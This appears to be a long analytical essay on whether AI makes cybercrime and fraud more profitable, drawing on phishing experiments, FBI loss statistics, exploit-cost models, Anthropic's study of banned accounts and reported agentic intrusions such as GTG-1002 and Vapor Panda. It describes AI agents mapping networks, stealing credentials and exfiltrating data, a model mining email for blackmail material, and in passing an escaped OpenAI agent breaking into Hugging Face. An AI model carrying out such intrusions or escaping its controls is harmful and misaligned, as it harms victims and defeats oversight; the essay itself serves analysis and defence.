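Personalising more than doubled the click rate, but a researcher with seven minutes per target achieved a higher rate still. The university had warned staff of a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this made little difference, since the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 without that exemption.

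People with the most information online clicked about half as often as the others. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it in vaguer terms, which fits Francia and colleagues' finding that details help only when they suit the recipient. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment, now dated, that sent emails to 101 people, mostly recruited around universities. Of those sent ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent emails by human experts and 54% of those sent emails by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI could be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The participants had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so a message from a stranger did not surprise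 them.

In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 684 people in one large organisation received AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside it. Of these, 12.7% clicked and 5.1% went on to enter data. Click rates varied widely with the pretext. One AI-written email on a timely topic drew clicks from 17.6% of recipients, while one on a common phishing theme drew clicks from 0.5%.

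### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a phisher spends about one cent per email on new domain names, because spam filters block the old ones. Adding that cent to the costs in the German experiment gives about 26 cents per click for a generic email and 40 cents for one that AI has personalised. Bulk email is still the cheaper source of clicks. Personalising makes sense when the criminal has a limited list of targets, such as the staff of one company. It then adds three cents per email and brings about six more clicks per 100 emails, which works out to 49 cents per extra click.

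AI has made tailored phishing cheap enough for attacks on a chosen group, but it is still far too expensive for bulk spam that earns very little per email. One spammer earned $2,800 from 350 million emails. Personalising all of them at three cents each would have cost him $10.5 million.

Whether such an attack makes a profit depends on how many clicks lead to a payment, which nobody has measured well. Heiding and colleagues borrow a 2.35% rate from ordinary online marketing and assume $136 per victim. They add $16,120 for building the AI system and value the criminal's time at the world average wage. With their 54% click rate, the criminal breaks even after 9,878 targets. With the 10% rate from Germany, the same formula gives about 69,000 targets, and at their lowest assumed payment rate, 0.6% of clicks, he never breaks even. But AI agents have probably made the system much cheaper to build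 since then.

### An AI that chats for a week

Gressel and colleagues also tested week-long conversations, in which 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

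The participants trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. When it forgot someone's name, a casual apology was enough to repair the damage. But the two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain part of the gap. Participants had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment did not test whether an AI can hold the interest of a stranger who has no reason to reply, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

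The gangs themselves have been slower to replace people with AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI running the whole scam. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the model, though that price difference may no longer hold. All these experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so they probably understate what today's models can do.

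### Official losses

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Total losses rose by 26%. For the first time, the bureau also separately counted complaints that mentioned AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, which is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of total losses.

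The count depends on what victims noticed and wrote down. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's warning that the count may be too low, and a victim can't tell whether a language model polished the messages she received. The count could also be too high, since a victim might mention AI only because the fake investment promised profits from an AI trading program.

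Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion, of which the FBI linked $632 million, or 7%, to AI. Yet every recent insider whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described daily use of ChatGPT. If compounds like the ones they worked in run a large part of these scams, AI was involved in far more than 7% of the losses. That doesn't show that AI helped much, because a worker who translates his messages with ChatGPT might have done nearly as well with an older translation program.

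### Faked voices and plainer lies

The FBI's list of AI methods includes cloned voices, fake profiles and identity documents, and videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These get most of the publicity, but business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss and asks for a payment, cost $3 billion in 2025, according to ASIS International. That is more than three times the losses in all complaints that mentioned AI. Some of these criminals surely use AI too, but the basic method is an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, which needs no special technology. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian, Evaldas Rimasauskas, took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook with forged invoices and emails in a real supplier's name.

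A faked video is worth its extra cost when the victim wants proof of identity. In early 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which his colleagues, including the finance chief, were all fakes. Police said the initial email had made him suspicious, but the call overcame his doubts. Most accounts departments ask for much less proof, so email remains the cheapest method that works against them. Romance-baiting gangs use face-swapping mainly for brief calls with victims who want to see the person they are writing to. Gangs have also used human stand-ins for such calls, so AI makes an existing trick cheaper.

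Real pictures work as well as AI-generated ones when nobody intends to check them. A scammer collecting money for earthquake victims can use genuine footage of an earlier earthquake with a false caption, and a romance scammer can use a stranger's photographs under an invented name. Both cost almost nothing and contain no trace of digital forgery for software to detect. Scammers need AI only when the scam requires a picture that doesn't exist, such as a particular politician recommending a particular investment.

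### Whether AI has made fraud worse

Reported losses in America rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Victims linked $893 million of that year's losses to AI. Even if AI caused all of those losses and there had been none like them the year before, they would explain only about a fifth of the rise. AI could explain the whole rise only if it also caused losses nearly four times as large that victims didn't connect with it, which is possible but not supported by any figures.

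More reporting may explain part of the rise. Complaints increased by 17%, and the average loss per complaint by about 7%, from roughly $19,300 to $20,700. If people had only become more willing to report small losses, the average should have fallen. But the totals are consistent with better reporting of large losses.

Organised scam compounds are a stronger candidate. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and they cite an estimate that criminals have laundered over $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The gangs were running these scams at scale before they adopted language models. But the compounds' growth is hard to separate from their use of AI, because ChatGPT lets the same workers approach victims in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

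Changes in payment methods also matter. A bank has less time to stop an instant transfer than a slow one, and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. ASIS International reports that cryptocurrency investment fraud cost $7.2 billion in 2025, most of the losses from investment fraud. One year's figure isn't enough to tell how much of the increase is due to faster payment, but cheaper conversation with victims would be worth much less to the gangs without an irreversible way to get paid.

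Some of the most lucrative frauds need little help from AI to find victims. Recovery scammers offer, for a fee, to get back money that someone lost to another scam. Herley pointed out that people who fall for one fraud are promising targets for this one, so scammers with a list of people already defrauded can avoid the expense of screening for likely victims. The FBI received about 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, more than the losses in all complaints that mentioned AI.

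If AI were already making poorer victims worth pursuing on a large scale, the number of victims should rise while the average loss falls. In the FBI's totals, both rose. But the totals mix many kinds of crime, so a shift towards investment scams could hide a fall in the average loss within each type of scam. Figures for each type over several years would be a better test. British card fraud has shown the expected pattern since 2016, with more than twice as many online cases and a much smaller average loss, but most of that period came before criminals had capable language models.

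## Which attacks begin to pay, and what still limits them

If cheap conversation makes poorer victims worth a fraudster's time, cheap computer work could do the same for people who break into machines. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple formula for what an attack is worth to someone who wants money:

*value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit*

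An attacker who gets *g* from each of *n* victims makes a profit of *n(g − v) − F* on the exploit, where *F* is the fixed cost and *v* the variable cost per victim, as before. Profit rises if each victim yields more, if there are more victims, or if the exploit gets cheaper.

Criminals have usually had to choose between targeted attacks and scalable ones. Carlini and colleagues predict that language models will remove this tradeoff. They expect more attacks on software with few users, and large-scale attacks tailored to each victim.

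### Software with few users

Most of the cost of an exploit has nothing to do with how many people use the program. Somebody has to take the program apart, understand it, find a flaw and make the exploit work. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, since fewer people have tested the smaller program, but it doesn't cost a thousandth as much. In this example, with invented numbers, an attacker earns ten cents per user:

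| | Popular program | Rare program |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Income | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of an exploit | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit | $900,000 | −$4,000 |
| Profit if exploits cost a hundredth as much | $999,000 | $950 |

The cheaper exploit makes attacking the rare program profitable rather than a loss, but attacking the popular program still earns about a thousand times as much. A criminal who has to supervise each attack would ignore the $950, just as card thieves ignored a working attack on chip cards while an easier one paid better. Rare programs become attractive targets if an AI can attack a thousand of them unattended, or if the makers of popular programs fix flaws so fast that little is left to exploit.

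Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, look for flaws in the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. The model cost $270 to run, or about $14 per real flaw and $90 per serious one. To recover that $90, an attacker would have to earn at least nine cents from each user of an extension. He would have to earn more to cover checking the flaw and building the exploit, which the model could not do. The researchers judged that the attack was not yet profitable.

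They reported the flaws to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem. Attackers can keep profiting from a flaw that nobody fixes. In the work-averse model, rare programs would have a very low patching rate, which partly offsets their small number of users.

A program with only 50 users may also be worth attacking if one of them is important, such as a water company. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that some infrastructure relies on barely maintained components, such as the small computers inside other equipment. An intruder could use one as a foothold and attract little notice.

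One premise of the prediction is out of date. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. Claude Mythos Preview has since flagged thousands of candidate flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). That paper warns against treating a bug, a vulnerability, a working exploit and an accepted fix as the same product, and a list of candidate flaws does not by itself give an attacker access to a system. Still, if AI makes exploits for popular programs cheaper too, criminals have less reason to target rarely used ones.

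Much then depends on who uses the new tools first. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, reports that three software makers that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before, though this doesn't show how many flaws remain. Such companies can pay for these scans, but the developer of a browser extension who doesn't answer email probably won't. I therefore expect the prediction about rare software to prove right mainly because that software is neglected.

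### Attacks fitted to each victim

Criminals use ransomware on all victims alike because nearly everyone wants their files back. But some victims have backups, and some would pay far more to keep a secret than to recover their files. A criminal who controls a million computers can't read all the files on them to find out which victims these are.

To test whether a language model could find passwords in email, Carlini and colleagues used about half a million public emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An older tool for spotting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just over 30% of the items it flagged were false alarms. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% false alarms. The older tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues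 calculated that the model was the better buy if a password was worth more than about 40 cents, assuming that removing false alarms cost nothing. People emailed passwords more freely then, so a modern mailbox would probably yield fewer.

The gap was wider in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the older tool found only 21 passwords in each language, while the model's count varied by no more than 6% across languages. Victims who were partly protected because criminals' tools were written for English may lose that protection.

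Finding a secret is harder than finding a password, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's mail, described the people they wrote to, and correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. No other model tested could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total was $3,000 for 150 mailboxes, the attacker would spend $20 per mailbox and $3,000 to find one secret usable for blackmail. If 30% of blackmail victims paid, each payment would have to be $10,000 just to cover the cost of reading the mail, not counting the cost of breaking into the mailboxes.

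Prices were already falling quickly. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. Carlini and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of a given level of performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold in three years, depending on the task. If it has kept falling at those rates since May 2025, the $60 search for passwords would now cost between $1.70 and $19, and the blackmailer would need between about $280 and $3,100 from each victim who pays. These figures are extrapolations, but the cost of breaking into the Zero Energy network fell 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that prices are still falling.

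A model's errors matter less to a criminal than to most businesses. If a model wastes one attempt in ten on a secret that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of his income and doesn't face lawsuits over the errors.

### Finding victims at fifty cents an attempt

Cheaper attempts also change Herley's calculation about viable targets. The table keeps his case, in which 1 person in 10,000 is viable and each success earns $1,000. The last column shows how much more common the signs an attacker looks for must be among viable targets than among everyone else.

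| Cost per attempt | Successes needed | How much commoner the signs must be |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 20 | 500 times |
| $5 | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| $0.50 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |

A criminal might choose targets by signs that are as good as a mammogram, meaning they are about 14.5 times more common among viable targets than among other people. Out of a million people, he would attack about 65,000 and find 94 victims, earning $94,000. This would cost him over $3 million at $50 an attempt, but about $32,500 at 50 cents, leaving a profit of about $61,500. He would break even at $1.44 an attempt, so a tenfold fall in cost, from $50 to $5, would not be enough.

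The number of attacks grows much faster than the number of victims. With signs good enough to make a $50 attack profitable, the attacker tries about 1,050 people and succeeds with 50. With the cheaper attack and poorer signs, he tries 62 times as many people and succeeds with almost twice as many. Most of the extra attacks reach people who were never going to pay, so a surge in attempts is weak evidence of a similar rise in losses.

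However, the number of viable targets grows as the cost of attacking falls, because poorer people become worth attacking. If they greatly outnumber rich people, attacking them may add more victims than reaching more of the original hundred.

A hundredfold fall in cost is plausible for some kinds of work. In the German phishing experiment, a researcher spent seven minutes on each personalised email, or $2.92 at $25 an hour, while the AI version cost three cents. But the human emails drew more than twice as many clicks. A hundredfold fall also requires every part of the cost to fall. If $5 of the original $50 went on something AI can't provide, such as a single-use phone number or payment account, each attempt still costs at least $5, and a criminal with signs as good as a mammogram still loses money.

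### When the next stage stays the same

The same problem arises between the stages of an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ransomware gang breaks into five companies a month and can negotiate with six. If AI makes its intruders ten times as productive, the gang gets into 50 companies a month but can still negotiate with only six, so the number of attacks that might earn money rises from five to six, or 20%.

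Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* explains why this may happen often. Automating a stage that was already cheap changes little, and automating an expensive one moves the bottleneck elsewhere. Many stages also have diminishing returns. A phisher who writes emails faster soon runs out of employees whose jobs and interests are easy to find online, and each further target then takes more work. One specialist the institute consulted said that government hackers who attack infrastructure are limited by the intelligence they need, since they already have the technical ability.

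The gang in the example can get around its bottleneck by selling the access it doesn't need, although a glut would push down the price. It can also pick the six richest companies out of 50, which may raise its income by much more than 20%. This fits Golden Gate Institute's view that AI helps attackers most when it improves the quality of their attacks, because better attacks do not require extra activity that defenders might notice.

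### Getting paid, getting caught and losing the method

An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows a cost that AI doesn't reduce. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet operate a large bank's website as a thief might, and it worked through the menus and forms for a $500 transfer for about $3. But the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, so a thief who had only hijacked the web page would have failed. Even with the confirmation, the thief would have needed an account to receive the money, and cheaper AI doesn't make money mules more willing to lend their accounts.

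Insurance claims also suggest that criminals favor attacks that easily yield money. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), a post by the cyber insurer Resilience, reports that phishing, other deception and fraudulent transfers caused 17.7% of its clients' losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% in the first half of 2026. A few large claims can skew one insurer's figures, and a share can rise because other losses fell.

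The risk of arrest grows with the number of attacks. If each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the police to the attacker, the chance that they have found him is about 10% after 100 attacks and 63% after 1,000. If he then had to repay $9.17 million, as Volkov did, the risk would add about $9,170 to the expected cost of every attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so computing is a minor expense by comparison for an attacker within reach of the police. An attacker who stays in a country that won't extradite him faces a much smaller risk. AI may also lower the risk a little by reducing how many accomplices could give the attacker away.

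Some gangs limit themselves for this reason. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its partners attacked a children's hospital. Governments also hold back, because their own systems are vulnerable to retaliation.

A method can also stop working because too many people use it. One specialist told the institute that when an easy exploit appears, ransomware gangs all use it at once, and within a couple of weeks they have "used up" the vulnerable organisations. The number of attacks then falls until the next exploit. Gangs have become faster. According to *SoK*, the security company Mandiant put the average gap between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018–2019 and at only 5 days for 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, which means attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. Most of the fall came before AI could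 find flaws in real software, and since records seldom show which tool was used in an attack, nobody knows how much of the rest is due to AI.

Attackers have little left to gain from speed alone. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 54 days, about 94% of them are still open five days after the patch, so starting earlier adds few victims. A large increase in attacks would have to come from more exploits. AI weakens one of the old restraints on attackers, because a gang that can replace an exploit for $2,000 has less reason to save it.

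Defenders also react to attacks. An employee who reports a phishing email can lead the administrator to block the whole campaign, and a wave of successful attacks may push companies to spend more on security. Golden Gate Institute calls these responses thermostatic, because more attacks lead to responses that make further attacks harder. But they take time. A company that installs a patch without testing it may break its own systems, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can try another. The institute therefore expects fast change to favour attackers until things settle down, which may not happen.

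Most of these limits apply to people who want money and fear prison. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research centre GovAI, considers malware that spreads by itself and destroys data, so its makers need not collect any money. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. GovAI models attackers' willingness separately from their capability, which seems right, since AI can make attackers more capable without making them more willing. The survey was a pilot, so its figures are better read as a sign of what experts fear than as a forecast.

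### A model of nine attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempt to put numbers on a wider range of attacks. Their nine scenarios run from an amateur who alters invoices to a leading state's spies stealing missile designs. In each, the expected yearly harm is

*attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

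To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, gaining wider permissions and copying data out. They leave out tactics the attack doesn't need and assume the attacker must succeed at every remaining step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

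The fullest example is a ransomware gang of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, the gang has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its tools, 70% of gaining wider permissions, 65% of moving through the network and 80% of encrypting the files. Multiplying these by the chances for the remaining steps, which succeed more often, gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Ten such gangs making 200 attempts each a year would succeed 128 times and do about $102 million of damage. About 30% of the victims would pay the ransom.

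These numbers are another example of a bottleneck. If AI let attackers get in every time, the chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 10.7%. The weakest step already works half the time, so perfecting any single step can at most double the number of successes. Perfecting both getting in and running the tools would more than triple the chance of success, to about 21%.

The estimates for attacks without AI come from police and company reports, news stories and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given problem and all the easier ones. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, did this for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the part of five experts, and one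 human expert checked for implausible answers. The results cover the best AI of October 2025 and a hypothetical "saturated" AI that solves every problem in both sets.

They define the effect of AI on the number of attacks as

*volume uplift = (attempts × attackers with AI) / (attempts × attackers without AI)*

where attempts are counted per attacker per year. A value of 2 means twice as many attacks, whether because old attackers do more or because new ones join in. The table gives the results that differ most by attacker and target, for the AI of October 2025 unless it says otherwise.

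| Attacker | Target | Modelled effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Small firms, through altered invoices | Largest rise in harm; one of the two largest rises in volume |
| One to three people with bought passwords | Organisations with valuable data | The other of the two largest rises in volume |
| Ransomware gangs | Small companies | More gangs and many more successful attacks |
| Ransomware gangs | Large companies | Few new gangs; slightly more successes; total harm falls |
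| State hackers | Power companies | More attackers turn to large companies, mainly with saturated AI, but successes rise more against small ones |
| The best-resourced spies | Weapons makers | Volume and total harm both fall |

Total harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and was higher still with saturated AI. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helps them, although with 2025 AI, harm from amateurs rose most. The ransomware results suggest that AI increases the number of attacks on small companies before it enables gangs to move on to large ones.

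Some experts said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted, since LockBit, once the largest, asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit. A newcomer working alone lacks a name that victims recognise and fear. Other experts doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often if that drew attention. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for a rise in harm in any scenario.

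Getting paid was one of the steps whose chance of success the experts disagreed about most, and their disagreement matters for Carlini and colleagues' prediction of tailored extortion. Those who expected AI to help thought it could find more damaging material in the stolen files and argue more persuasively in the victim's language. Sceptics answered that whether a company pays depends on its policy and its backups, and that gangs already set demands according to what the company can afford. Asking for more may put it out of business. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about companies. Their argument is weaker for individuals, whose files a gang has never had time to read, but an unknown blackmailer would have to convince each victim that he will keep quiet once paid.

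### How far to trust the estimates

The fall in attacks by the best spies is probably not real. The simulated experts did say that AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled people and slow them down, but a top spy agency would stop using a tool that did this. Murray and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is statistical. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate the average from the lowest plausible value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest plausible value *b*:

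*average = (a + 4m + b) / 6*

Suppose the estimate without AI ranges from 1 to 40 attacks, with 10 the most likely number, which gives a weighted average of 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference keeps the 10 but gives a narrower range, from 5 to 15. The weighted average drops to 10, so the number of attacks appears to fall by 26% even though the expert expects no change. The simulated experts did tend to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which may also explain the fall in harm from ransomware against large companies.

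Human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against small companies. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, so those scenarios may understate the effect of AI. But agreement with the nine human experts would not prove much either, because no data exist to check anyone's estimates. One of the nine humans apparently overlooked the figure without AI and gave an estimate a third as large.

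The starting figures are uncertain too. Murray and colleagues estimated how many attacks a gang attempts in a year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. For ransomware against small companies with the AI of 2025, the simulated experts put yearly harm between about $9 million and $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

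The model assumes that defenders do not respond and that every attacker has full use of the AI, with no safeguards, which raises its estimates. The estimates are also based on older AI, which lowers them. The AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that set the 2025 level, could, on a limited budget, reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Since GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network unaided, the saturated setting is probably the better guide to today's models. For ransomware against small companies, the most likely values in that setting are about 18 gangs making 250 attempts each, compared with 10 gangs making 200 each without AI. That is about 2.2 times as many attempts, a much smaller increase than the fall in the cost of an exploit might suggest.

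The model is least useful for the attacks that Carlini and colleagues predict. Volume uplift is a ratio to the number of attacks without AI, so it is undefined when that number is zero. The number would be close to zero for blackmail based on an AI's reading of a million mailboxes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new attacks need a different method.

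## What attackers have done with AI so far

Murray and colleagues had to rely on experts' estimates of how much AI would help each kind of attacker, with no data to check them against. AI developers, security companies and governments have since published many records of real attacks, but each sees only part of an attack. An AI developer can read what a criminal asked its model to do but seldom learns how the attack ended, while a security company sees the break-in but has to infer whether an AI carried it out.

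### Banned accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the largest set of records from an AI developer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious hacking. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found a larger number of accounts, and the researchers kept those with enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods that Murray and colleagues also used. The researchers made 13,873 matches, spread over all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

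| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with preparation, which an attacker can do on his own computer. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a victim's network. Malware is mostly a fixed cost, while working inside a network is a variable one, so AI seems to have reduced attackers' fixed costs more than their variable costs that year. But some attackers may not have needed help inside the network. The Lynx intruder, for example, already had an administrator's password.

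The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

A rise that large in 832 accounts is very unlikely to be chance, but a change in attackers' behaviour is only one possible cause. The same request scores higher when the model is more capable. Anthropic also got better at finding dangerous accounts, which Guru and colleagues accept may explain part of the rise. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and Anthropic's automated classifiers supplied part of the harm score. When the researchers removed the skill grade as a check, the accounts stayed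 in nearly the same order. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't test whether the rest of the scoring stayed constant over the year.

The kinds of request changed in the same direction, and this evidence doesn't depend on the score. Attempts to list the accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data out of a network rose by 6.2%, while tool building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These shifts are modest, but they suggest that attackers had begun to use Claude during break-ins as well as before them.

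The accounts are a poor sample of attackers in general, because they belong to people who chose Claude, got caught and left a detailed trail. An attacker who split his work into innocent-looking requests could easily escape notice, and one who ran an open-weight model on his own machine could not appear at all. Requiring detail probably also favours busy accounts over those that asked one or two questions. The study therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of hackers use AI to write malware. It also counts what people used the model for, not how many victims they had. The study period ended the month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

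Anthropic gave 11 months of the same data to the telecoms company Verizon for the 2026 edition of its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Where the report uses that data, its agreement with the study is not independent confirmation.

### An agent that ran the break-in

One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Its espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

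GTG-1002 connected Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to freely available security-testing tools and let the agent run them. The agent mapped dozens of internet-facing services, used a flaw in a public web server to get inside, collected login credentials there and used them to reach other parts of the victim's systems. It decided what to probe next without instructions and adapted to unexpected software. Then it gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. Human operators set the overall direction and directed the final download.

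This is the strongest evidence so far for a change in kind. Targeted attacks used to be expensive largely because a skilled person had to read the results of each step and choose the next one. If software makes those choices, one operator can run targeted attacks on many victims at once.

Every individual step of GTG-1002 was ordinary, and a team of human hackers could have done the same work with more people and more time. By that standard, it made an old kind of attack cheaper. The MITRE catalogue can't settle whether the attack was a new kind, because it lists what an attacker does to a computer and has no entry for who decides the next step. All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study fitted the catalogue's existing categories. When a government agency reports that AI-assisted attacks involve no new techniques, this gap in the catalogue may be part of the reason.

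In Anthropic's next collection of cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026).

An attacker whose behaviour matched Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the attacker's malware, and rebuilt it if so. Allodi and colleagues had treated disguising malware as a small, automatable part of the work needed to keep using an old exploit, and AI agents reduce that work further.

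Hackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 access tokens (digital passes that let software log in) from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the same hackers went from a developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

An operation run partly by undergraduates at a Chinese university had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Each would still need a working exploit, but even a few real ones would be a remarkable result for students.

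Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and it says they are not typical. They are good evidence of what a small group can now do, but a weak basis for estimating how many groups do it.

### A state campaign with free tools

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported an operation by a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it believes works for the Chinese state. Kapko (2026) reports in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries since 17 October and compromised about 140 of them within 11 days. For some of the 140, CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded. The targets included foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and the offices of a European country's president and prime minister.

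Over the previous 15 years, the human intruders CrowdStrike tracked typically typed up to 40 commands an hour, while Vapor Panda's agents sometimes exceeded 1,500. Command counts overstate what agents accomplish, because agents try many useless things, as OpenAI's escaped agent did on its way into Hugging Face. The number of victims is more informative. There were 140 in 11 days, or about 13 a day.

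Vapor Panda did this with Artex and a DeepSeek model, the same free tool and cheap model that the FBI found criminals using. A state could surely afford something better but apparently didn't need to, as one would expect if governments also look for the cheapest method that works.

### From the forecast to the "marked rise"

In May 2025, before any of this happened, Britain's NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of break-ins by improving existing methods, and that it would not create new ones. The report expected most groups to repurpose commercial and open-source AI models. It also expected criminals to adapt penetration testing tools, which companies use to test their own defences, and sell them as a service. Artex running on DeepSeek fits this description fairly well, apart from the sale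 as a service.

The forecast was less accurate about who would benefit and how much people would still have to do. The NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full potential of AI in advanced operations, which is hard to reconcile with the case of the Chinese undergraduates. It also called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". Six months later, GTG-1002 still had a person making the important decisions. But in November 2026 Italy's cybersecurity agency described agents that compromised large numbers of systems within hours and worked in parallel without human help. The forecast may still hold for advanced attacks, since attacks of this kind mostly exploit well-known weaknesses. The NCSC had also warned that technical surprise was likely.

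Later British forecasts were also cautious about timing. In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 (Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*). At the start of November he said Britain was likely to face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028 (ABC News, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026). By the end of that month Switzerland had confirmed its first break-ins carried out with the help of an AI agent, and the victims included operators of critical infrastructure.

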